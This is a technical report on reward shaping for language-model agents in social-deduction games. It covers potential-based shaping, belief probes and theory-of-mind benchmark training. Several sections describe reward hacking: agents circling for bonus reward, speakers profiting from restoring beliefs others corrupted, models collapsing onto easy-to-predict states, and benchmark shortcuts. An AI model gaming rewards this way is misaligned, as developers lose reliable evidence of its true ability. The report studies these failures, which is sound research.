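# Belief-based and opponent-based reward shaping for language-model agents: how it works and when it rewards the measure instead of the understanding

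## Why multi-agent training adds rewards for beliefs

Belief-based and opponent-based reward shaping is a family of methods for training language models that play, bargain or talk with other agents. It is hard to tell from the final win, loss or deal which messages or moves helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way for things they can measure, such as a correct guess about an opponent's next move, a message that brings other players closer to the truth, or growing confidence in the right answer. Games with hidden information, like poker, Werewolf and Avalon, suit these methods because the game program has a record of every card and role and can check players' guesses.

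### Training a language model by reward

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it does. Here the policy is a language model, which takes the text so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling from those probabilities produces a message, a vote or a bet. The task reward comes from the game itself, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, the model plays, a program scores the play, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less so.

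"High-scoring" needs a standard of comparison. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each response with its siblings. The model responds to the same prompt *G* times, response *i* earns reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

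$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of a response and a negative one lowers it, with a limit on how much a single update can change it. Suppose four playthroughs from the same position produce one win and three losses. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the win gets an advantage of +1.73 and each loss gets −0.58.

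*FIPO* (2026) points out that every token in a response receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed. A group with identical rewards also teaches the model nothing, because the numerator of the advantage is zero for every response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the responses were wrong, so four losses out of four leave the model unchanged.

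Designers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, often the model as it stood before this training. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and β the price. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to text that the trained model writes. It is zero when they agree. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list three troubles it should hold back: drift away from ordinary language, over-optimisation of the reward, and forgetting of earlier abilities. The price varies a lot. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, while DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 0.001.

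The penalty's effect also depends on how it is implemented. Some programs subtract it from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training loss. Shah and colleagues showed that the usual GRPO version gives a biased estimate of the intended gradient. Training with it was still stable, whereas putting the same estimator in the reward led to collapse. Even when implemented perfectly, the penalty depends on how far the text has moved, so it can penalize a newly learned deduction as much as a newly learned trick.

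Multi-agent training also needs opponents, and in self-play the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the model. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use one shared policy to play both seats of two-player games such as Kuhn poker, so the opponent improves whenever the model does. A prompt assigns the seat, and the reward comes only at the end of the game. Because one seat's gain is the other's loss, the training signal can cancel out if the rewards are handled carelessly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two advantages cancel exactly when the same output is scored in both seats and the scores are normalised in one GRPO group. To avoid such problems, Liu and colleagues subtract a separate running average of reward for each game and seat. Without this subtraction, their models stopped writing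 out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

### What a win or loss leaves out

In an example game of Werewolf, four villagers play against one hidden werewolf and win only if the vote removes the wolf. Red, the villager in training, notices that Grey's account of the night contradicts an earlier claim and infers that Grey is the wolf. Red argues the case and votes for Grey, but Blue, Green and Grey vote for Yellow. Yellow leaves the game and the villagers lose.

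Red's task reward is −1. If other playthroughs in the group ended in wins, the update makes everything Red wrote less probable, including the correct deduction. Conversely, a villager who votes for the wrong player still gets +1 if the others find the wolf. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why win-or-loss training worked poorly in its version of the game Among Us.

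In principle, the noise in the task reward averages out. A correct vote wins more often than a wrong one, so over enough games, training should favor good inference. But the reward is a very diluted signal of whether any one inference was good, because the same number also depends on dozens of messages, several other players and some luck.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the final result alone (1 if the player's side won, 0 otherwise) across six hidden-role games. In Werewolf, the mean reward climbed to about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Spyfall, a game of questions and answers, it stayed roughly flat around 0.40. Secret Hitler had the highest final reward, about 0.63, perhaps because its elections and policy votes leave clearer evidence about who is on which team. The curves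 clearly show that training was unstable, but I would not use them to rank the games, because the error bands cover games within a training step and not repeated training runs.

In a second experiment from the same work, which isolates the cause better, outcome reward worked where the outcome depended largely on one inference. In Avalon, the good side includes Merlin, who secretly knows the evil players. If the evil side fails its missions, its Assassin can still win by naming Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained the player in one role at a time and kept the win-or-loss reward. Of the four roles they tried, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its messages during the missions became brief agreement, and its effort went into the final guess.

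Language models add another difficulty because they write out reasoning before they act. A low reward may come from a bad deduction or from a bad move after a good deduction. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the reward alone cannot distinguish the two.

Designers can respond by redistributing the task reward. One team in the *MINDGAMES* (2026) competition passed credit back to earlier, logically linked actions, giving them full credit in won games and reduced credit in lost ones. Red's good vote still earns less credit if the game is lost because Blue and Green voted badly.

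### Adding a reward for something measured

The other response is to pay for the good vote itself:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}$$

An auxiliary reward, $R_{\text{aux}}$, is an extra reward for something measured during the task, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a correct vote earns +1 and λ is 0.5. Four lost playthroughs, two of them with correct votes, then have total rewards of −0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model can learn from the lost games. With the task reward alone, all four advantages would be zero.

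If λ is set to 0.01 in the same example, the totals become −0.99, −0.99, −1 and −1, but dividing by the standard deviation still produces advantages of +1 and −1. So even with a small λ, the auxiliary reward determines the whole update in groups where every game ended the same way. *ABBEL* (2025), which grades the written summaries of belief an agent keeps, omits the division for those grades to avoid over-optimising them.

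Some designs drop the task reward entirely. In their full-game training, Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct role guesses, influence on votes, and intermediate events, and used the win rate as an outside check. An extra reward can also lower task performance, even when it is harmless in itself. When DeepSeek-AI rewarded a model for keeping its reasoning in one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell slightly.

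An auxiliary loss adds a supervised training target, such as the name of the true werewolf, which the model learns directly rather than through reward. The loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right name. Each update pushes *p* up even if the model would not have produced that name by itself, whereas a reward can only reinforce a right answer that the model happens to sample. But the loss requires a known right answer. The game program records who the werewolf is, but nobody knows the right sentence for Red to say, so Sarkar and colleagues train listening with an auxiliary loss and speaking with an auxiliary reward.

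Reward shaping is easy to confuse with opponent shaping. In reward shaping, the designer adds auxiliary rewards to guide learning towards the task reward. In opponent shaping, an agent acts to steer how another player learns or responds, as when a negotiator rejects every low offer until the other side stops making them.

### Reading a belief from a language model

A designer must turn a belief into a number before rewarding it. A measured belief is a probability about a hidden fact, read from a model's token probabilities, stated answer or internal activations.

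Token probabilities are the measure of belief that takes the least computation. The program asks Red for a vote and reads the probability of each player's name before Red writes anything. These probabilities change gradually as evidence arrives, so even a small shift can earn a small reward. They also depend on how the question is worded, and a vote can reflect strategy as well as opinion. A player who votes with the majority only to avoid suspicion will seem to suspect someone they don't.

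Asking a model to state a probability, such as "70 per cent that Grey is the wolf", separates its opinion from its move, at least in principle. How far to trust the answer seems to depend on the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of them Werewolf. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For highly capable models, this number ranked held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, and stated probabilities were relatively good measurements of it. Less capable models did much worse, which is a concern for anyone training small models on their stated beliefs. The game experiments of Zhang and colleagues used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

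*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token log-probabilities do not explain a model's stated confidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to detect when a stated belief leaves something out. If a model's choice still helps predict the truth once its stated probability is known, the model acted on information that its statement omitted.

The remaining method is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts the hidden fact from the model's internal activations. Probes can detect information that is missing from the model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 items of a balanced yes-or-no test, scoring at chance, while a probe on its activations classified 89.8 per cent of them correctly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026)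 likewise found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that probes were more accurate than stated answers in four of five comparisons in games.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Probes also need labelled examples, and a linear probe misses information that is encoded nonlinearly. It is also unclear whether the signal would survive training the model on it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found better-calibrated confidence in models' activations than in their words, but it leaves open whether training a model to report that confidence would sharpen or degrade the internal signal.

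### Whose belief earns the reward

Belief rewards differ in whose belief they score:

- The agent's belief about another player, meaning what that player thinks, intends or will do next. He and colleagues have the model write down its opponent's last intention, the move the opponent expects from it, and the opponent's next move. A judge model then compares these with what the opponent wrote and did.
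- Other players' beliefs. The agent speaks, and its reward depends on how far the listeners' measured beliefs move in the desired direction.
- The agent's own belief about a hidden fact, such as a secret word or the identity of the werewolf. *CaM-Wolf* (2026), a Werewolf agent, earns +1 for a correct conclusion about a player's role and −1 for a wrong one, alongside other terms.

(A hidden role concerns a player, but it belongs with the hidden facts: the deal fixes it, and no change of mind can alter it.)

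A first-order belief is about the world or another player, such as "Grey is the wolf." A second-order belief is about what another player believes, such as "Blue thinks that Yellow is the wolf." Red needed both. Red's deduction about Grey was sound, but the vote failed because Red had not worked out what Blue and Green believed or what might change their minds. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend.

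In this report, understanding an opponent means inferring its state from its behaviour, revising that inference when the opponent changes, and using it to choose actions. Accurate prediction is not enough. A poker agent that has learned one training partner's habit of bluffing with low cards may predict that partner almost perfectly, but keep predicting bluffs from a held-out opponent (one absent from training) that never bluffs. Another agent might notice immediately that the new opponent doesn't bluff, but not change how it bets.

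Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. A belief reward is a measurable proxy for the understanding the designer wants, so training can raise the score without improving that understanding. Zhang and colleagues give the example of persuasion, where rewarding an agent for swaying other players can increase its influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate.

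## How an added reward can change the best strategy

An auxiliary reward helps when it favours the same policies as the task reward. When the two disagree, training can work exactly as intended and still produce a worse player. Suppose policy A has a task score of 0.6 and a belief score of 0.5, while policy B has a task score of 0.5 and a belief score of 0.9. With the belief score weighted by λ, their totals are

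$$A: 0.6 + 0.5\lambda \qquad\qquad B: 0.5 + 0.9\lambda$$

B has the higher total reward when 0.4λ is greater than 0.1, which means λ is above 0.25. At λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, so an algorithm that maximises total reward will choose B even though it plays worse.

B has a higher total than A when λ exceeds the task score B loses divided by the belief score it gains. If A's task score were only 0.51, this would happen at any λ above 0.025. A small λ can therefore still change which policy is best, but it limits how much task score is lost. If belief scores always lie between 0 and 1, the policy with the highest total can fall at most λ short of the best possible task score, because the belief reward can't make up for a larger loss. That limit no longer holds if the agent can keep collecting belief reward every turn.

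A bicycle simulation from 1998 is the standard example of an agent exploiting an added reward. As Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a small reinforcement-learning agent extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect that reward instead of going to the goal. If an agent is rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away, it gains reward on every lap.

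### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ(*s*), a number for each state *s* of the game, usually higher for more promising states. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

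where γ, the discount factor, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 1, moving to a better state pays exactly what moving back costs.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra reward over a game of *T* steps, discounting each step in the usual way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

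Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). If the potential at the end of the game is zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In the example above, A and B would have had equal belief scores, and no value of λ could have put B ahead.

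Suppose γ = 1 and the potentials during a short game are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, followed by 0 when it ends. The extra rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, which add up to −0.2. The last reward is −0.4 because the potential drops from 0.4 to 0 when the game ends.

Belief rewards usually leave out the final term, −Φ(*s*_T). Their total is then Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀), so the agent gets more reward for finishing with a high belief, whether it wins or loses. A designer may want that, but it adds a second objective, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best strategy for the original objective stays the best. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 result by Grześ that a nonzero final potential can change what the agent learns.

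The shaping must also use the same γ as the task, and the potential must stay within bounds. A state can be a whole history, which matters in games with hidden information, where a player knows only what it has seen and heard. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the result for potentials that depend on the history up to each turn. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version for a controller that directs a language-model agent, but sets every potential to zero in its experiments, so only the quality of the final result earns reward.

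According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an added reward without the potential form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Many such rewards are harmless in a particular game, but someone has to check. Converting a reward into a potential does not remove the need to check. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting arbitrary rewards into potentials that depend on actions and time, and a later finding that the conversion can itself change the best policy.

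Although potential-based rewards always cancel, they help by changing when the agent receives credit. With γ = 1, the extra rewards from turn *t* onwards add up to −Φ(*s*_t). An algorithm that credits each action with all the reward after it therefore credits the action at turn *t* with the task reward minus Φ(*s*_t). If Φ(*s*_t) is a good estimate of the result expected from that position, the difference shows whether play went better or worse than expected, which is more informative than the result alone.

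Ordinary GRPO doesn't credit each turn separately, since all the tokens in a playthrough share one advantage. Potential-based shaping adds −Φ(*s*₀) to the total of every playthrough from the same starting position, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, so shaping that met all the conditions would have no effect on the update. To benefit from such shaping, a designer needs an algorithm that assigns credit turn by turn.

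### Several agents learning at once

In a game with several learners, the best policy for one player depends on what the others do. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. With the other players' policies fixed, the telescoping sum shifts the value of each of player *i*'s policies by the same −Φ(*s*₀), so a change of policy that gained nothing before shaping still gains nothing. The argument applies to each player separately, so it holds however many of them receive shaping.

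Most games have more than one equilibrium, and shaping can affect which one the players learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learning agents, which keep a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives each agent 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent gets 10 if their next actions match and loses 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching on either action.

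Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72 per cent of 100 repeated experiments. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 per cent. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero, but the agents didn't learn to mismatch. They settled on the safe route, which was an equilibrium of the original game.

Devlin and Kudenko then tried an added reward that was not potential-based. It gave agents 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for a mismatch. Before the entry bonus, a mismatch now earned −10 + 30 = 20, compared with 10 for a match, and the agents learned to mismatch. The added reward had created a new equilibrium that was bad for both players in the original game.

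Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose table starts with the potentials already filled in. This helps explain why even a valid potential can steer the agents. The potential acts like an initial estimate of how good each state is. A single learner can correct a bad estimate with enough experience, but when two agents learn together, each one's early choices change what the other experiences, and they may settle into a different equilibrium before the estimate is corrected. The exact equivalence doesn't carry over to language models, which have no such table, but a potential can probably still steer them in self-play, since they also learn from each other's early behaviour.

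These results assume a fixed potential. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here *t* and *t′* are the times when the agent reaches the two states. The proof is the same telescoping sum, as long as each potential keeps the value it had when the agent reached the state. Suppose a belief rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the program then re-reads the same position with updated weights and gets 0.5, and the next message raises the belief to 0.6. The program gives rewards of 0.2 and then 0.1. These total 0.3, not the full rise of 0.4, because the two values for the middle position, 0.4 and 0.5, don't cancel.

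The proof also requires agents to choose actions by their relative values. The equivalence with an initial table fails because the table is set before the potential changes.

### Two belief rewards that break the sum

Rewarding an agent for a change in belief looks like potential-based shaping, with the belief as the potential. Two common design choices stop the reward terms from cancelling, apart from any problem with the final potential.

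One is to ignore falls in belief. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward a question-asking model for each rise in the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and set negative changes to zero. Suppose that probability goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1, and up to 0.4 again. The changes are

$$\ln 4,\quad -\ln 4,\quad \ln 4$$

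and their sum is ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as for a single rise from 0.1 to 0.4. With negative changes set to zero, the sum is 2 ln 4, or about 2.77. The agent ends with the same belief but earns twice as much for wavering on the way. Every further fall and recovery would add another ln 4, just as every lap paid the bicycle.

This would be hard to exploit on purpose, because the model has no access to the right answer while it plays. It could still learn a style of questioning that makes its beliefs swing. Auzina and colleagues also penalise extra turns and redundant questions, which discourages this, and their models asked fewer questions per game as training went on. They also had a practical reason for clipping, since large negative changes destabilised training.

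The other choice is to pay only the player who has just spoken. In the Among Us experiments, Sarkar and colleagues add up the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true impostor, and pay each speaker the change in that total after its message. Suppose the total starts at 1.0 and A, B and A speak in turn:

| Speaker | Total belief after the message | Reward to the speaker |
|---|---|---|
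| A | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| A | 1.7 | +0.6 |

A receives a reward of 1.2, although total belief rose by only 0.7. The two players' rewards add up to 0.7, but A's share leaves out the fall in belief during B's turn, so A earns reward for restoring belief that the group had already gained.

This gives A a reason to repair confusion instead of preventing it. If A had answered B's mistake in advance, raising the total from 1.0 to 1.7 and keeping it there, A would have earned 0.7. A earns 1.2 by letting B mislead the others and then correcting them, even though the group is no better informed at the end and, in a real game, someone might have voted before the correction.

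Rewarding A for every change in the total, including changes after B's messages, would make the sum cancel again except for the final potential. But A would then get credit and blame for what B says, which is noise that a speaking reward is supposed to remove. I think this trade-off is hard to avoid, because a reward that isolates one player's contribution has to ignore some of the changes that make the sum cancel.

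Both cases are analyses of which strategies the formulas would reward, not observed failures. Whether a model discovers such a strategy depends on how easily it can produce the behaviour, how large the task reward is, and what other penalties apply.

### When the potential comes from a model in training

In both designs, the beliefs come from models that are themselves learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result on changing potentials to keep improving a potential throughout training. But Bahrpeyma argues that when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters, the guarantee holds, at best, for an enlarged problem whose states include those parameters, and is not established for the original game.

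The term −Φ(*s*₀) left over from the telescoping sum was harmless because it was the same for every policy. But if the policy also supplies the potential, two policies can have different values of Φ at the same starting position. Suppose two versions of a model both finish with a belief of 0.5 in the right answer, but one starts at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Their log gains are ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and ln 50 ≈ 3.91. The second version gets more than twice the reward for reaching the same belief because its initial belief was lower.

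GRPO partly solves this problem because it compares playthroughs by the same version of the model. These share a starting belief, so a single update doesn't directly reward a worse one. But the measure can still shift between updates, and when it does, a rising reward is weak evidence that the questions are improving. The speaking reward has a similar weakness, since the same message can receive a higher or lower reward as its listeners learn. Sarkar and colleagues keep one crewmate's weights frozen, so at least part of the total reward comes from a listener that doesn't change.

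The calculation of advantages is another departure from the theorem, which concerns sums of future reward. Auzina and colleagues compute each turn's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards at the same turn in the other playthroughs. Each turn's reward includes the final outcome but not later changes in belief. Suppose opening question A earns 0.5 and leads to a follow-up that earns 0.1, while opening question B earns 0.1 and leads to a follow-up that earns 1.0. B leads to more belief reward in total, 1.1 against 0.6, but A gets the higher advantage on the opening turn if the final outcomes are equal.

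Comparing the same turn across playthroughs can also penalise earlier success. An agent that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 can gain at most ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 from its next question, while an agent still at 0.1 can gain up to ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The first agent's next question may score lower than the second's only because its earlier questions were good.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives direct experimental evidence that this step can ruin a reward that looks safe, although it tested single-agent tasks and predictions of the environment, not beliefs about hidden facts or opponents. Wang trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on household tasks in a text-based world. At each step the model predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. The intermediate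 scores cancel when these rewards are summed over an episode, so the total could never exceed 0.1, whereas completing the task earned 10.

Training collapsed in all eleven runs that combined this reward with GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation. In the household tasks, prediction accuracy approached 100 per cent while task success fell to about zero. When every attempt in a group failed, the division scaled small differences in prediction reward up to the size of a normal training signal, so reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help. The models drifted towards familiar situations that were easy to predict and failed more often, which produced more groups in which only the prediction reward differed between attempts.

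For the model with 4 billion parameters, removing only the division raised success from 1.0 to 51.6 per cent. The same setup with no prediction reward reached 52.6 per cent, so the reward no longer did harm, but it did not help either. The potential in these experiments scored the model's own predictions, so the original theorem would not have applied even without the division. Still, the recovery shows that the division was necessary for the collapse.

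Belief rewards don't always fail this way. Auzina and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, and their models improved with λ at 0.1, though training collapsed at 0.5 and above. The outcome may depend on how easily a model can raise the score without doing the task. Wang's agents could make their surroundings predictable by staying in familiar places, while a player of 20 Questions has no easy way to become confident of a word it doesn't know.

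Designers can also fade out the extra reward, so that only the task reward remains by the end of training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an algorithm that does this to recover the original objective. When Wang reduced the prediction reward slowly, however, the model still collapsed, and it did not recover during about 30 further steps with almost no prediction reward. A faster reduction, completed while the model was still improving, avoided the collapse, but the model ended at 40.1 per cent success, below the 49.5 per cent it reached with no prediction reward at all.

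## Rewarding correct answers about what others believe

The simplest belief reward uses a short story instead of a game. The model reads the story, answers a question about what a character believes, and earns a reward if the answer is correct. Answering is the whole task, so there is no separate task reward for the belief reward to conflict with. But a model can earn the reward without working out what anyone believes.

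### False beliefs and orders of belief

Psychologists test for theory of mind with false-belief questions. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move, but someone who tracks only the marble's location will say the box.

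Now suppose Sally secretly watched through the window. A zeroth-order question is where the marble is (the box). A first-order question is where Sally thinks it is (also the box). A second-order question is where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is (the basket, because Anne doesn't know Sally was watching). Each further order adds another "thinks".

*HI-TOM* (2023) introduced Hi-ToM, a set of Sally-and-Anne stories with questions up to the fourth order. A program generates the stories from templates in which characters enter rooms, move an object, talk and leave. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing is right about 6.7 per cent of the time, and that accuracy normally falls as the order rises.

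### High scores that did not transfer

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether rewarding correct answers teaches a skill that works on new material. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three datasets: Hi-ToM, FANToM (conversations that characters join and leave) and ExploreToM (stories built to be hard for language models). They trained a separate version on each dataset and each combination of datasets, seven in total. Each dataset supplied 900 training questions. A response earned 0.1 for following the required format and, if it did, another 1 for a correct answer.

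The models improved greatly on the datasets they trained on. For example, training on Hi-ToM alone raised accuracy on Hi-ToM from 44.4 to 82.9 per cent. But on OpenToM, which Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent. The untrained model scored 59.2 per cent when prompted to reason step by step.

Even a new question format removed the gain. A model trained on FANToM's two-choice questions answered 91.5 per cent of them correctly. But when asked to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, it scored 40.9 per cent, below the untrained model's 43.0.

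Training one model on ExploreToM lowered its accuracy on two-choice questions in FANToM, an unfamiliar dataset, from 27 to 14.5 per cent. Guessing should score about 50 per cent, so the model was already choosing the wrong answer systematically before this training. The drop may therefore reflect a stronger bias towards that answer rather than a lost ability.

The strangest result came from Hi-ToM itself. Sarangi and Salam trained further models on particular orders of question and tested each on all four:

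| Training questions | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never seen in training, and worst on the simplest ones.

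### What an inverted difficulty curve suggests

Answering a fourth-order question by reasoning takes several steps, and a model can make a mistake at any of them. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would answer 90 per cent of one-step questions correctly but only 66 per cent of four-step questions. A model that fails a quarter of the one-step questions but almost none of the four-step ones is probably not reasoning through those steps.

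Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that correctly answers 95 per cent of Hi-ToM questions overall and 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order ones. The rule is to answer with where the object was when the first character named in the question left. For "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the melon is?", the answer is where the melon was when Ann left, regardless of what Ben, Cara and Dan saw. When Zhong and colleagues trained their own model on Hi-ToM, it also did better on third- and fourth-order questions, scoring above 95 per cent on those and 89.5 per cent on first- and second-order ones.

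However, this rule can't fully explain the table. It should also work on first-order questions, but the model trained only on fourth-order questions scored just 35 per cent on first-order ones. That model probably learned some other pattern in the stories.

There is some evidence against a more charitable explanation, that the model learned to find the last moment when everyone named in the question was together. That would be sensible reasoning about shared knowledge, and it could make high-order questions easier, because the more people a question names, the fewer events they all saw. But it should also help with other stories, and on OpenToM's second-order questions about an object's location, the model trained on Hi-ToM scored 42 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the untrained model prompted to reason.

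Room for improvement doesn't explain the curve either. The untrained model scored low on higher orders and so had more to gain, but that explains a larger rise, not a higher final score. A 21-point gap on 300 test questions is also unlikely to be due to chance, although repeated training runs would make the result more secure.

### Evidence that models learned to track beliefs

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about larger models. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, plus a long-context version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The 3,200 training questions combined Hi-ToM-style questions up to the third order with questions from ExploreToM. Each response gained or lost 1 point for its format and 2 points for its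 answer.

The long-context model improved from 17.8 to 94.5 per cent on fourth-order questions, which were absent from training. It also improved from 54.9 to 81.1 per cent on ToMi, a separate dataset of false-belief stories. Its written reasoning often tracked what each character had seen. GPT-4.1 graded the reasoning for coherence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose from 0.52 before training to 0.72 after.

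Lu and colleagues also gave this reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, to see whether it contained useful information. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5 to 91.8 per cent, and it still reached 77.3 per cent when they removed the concluding sentence. So the reasoning contained useful information besides the answer. It might still have described a shortcut, since a sentence saying where the object was when Ann left would also help GPT-4o-mini.

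The smaller models' reasoning mostly disappeared. The 1.5-billion model's responses became 88 per cent shorter while its Hi-ToM accuracy rose from about 40 to 79 per cent. The smallest model reached 85.8 per cent on fourth-order questions, often by repeating its answer or copying the prompt's structure in place of written reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse".

Their results also contain hints of the inverted curve, since four of the five models scored higher on the new fourth-order questions than on the original Hi-ToM set, which covers every order. Supervised training on the correct answers, with no reward or written reasoning, did about as well as reinforcement learning. But it ruined the models' performance on school mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning left that intact.

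The transfer to ToMi is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and colleagues found that 75 per cent of ToMi can be answered with two simple rules, without tracking anyone's beliefs. The answer is the object's last container if the question contains "really" or "now", and its first container if the question contains "beginning". Lu and colleagues themselves concluded that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states.

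### Training on questions with fewer shortcuts

Better training questions might teach a more general skill. Zhong and colleagues audited eight datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to propose shortcuts, turned each proposal into code, and checked whether it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for associations between wording and correct answers. The four datasets that failed were Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi. OpenToM passed. So Sarangi and Salam had trained on three datasets with shortcuts and tested transfer on one where the audit found none.

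Zhong and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on OpenToM with GRPO, rewarding both the format and the answer. Its accuracy rose from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, and from 62 to 71 per cent on ExploreToM. Supervised training on the same data lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8 per cent. The gain on ToMATO is small, and ExploreToM is one of the datasets that failed the audit, so this is only modest evidence of transfer.

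Their test with altered stories is more convincing. They changed a few words, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed. Accuracy on OpenToM fell from 89.1 to 81.2 per cent for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 83.1 to 66.0 per cent for the one trained on answers alone. A model relying on superficial cues should have failed many more of the altered questions, so the model trained with reinforcement learning was probably using the facts that determined the answer.

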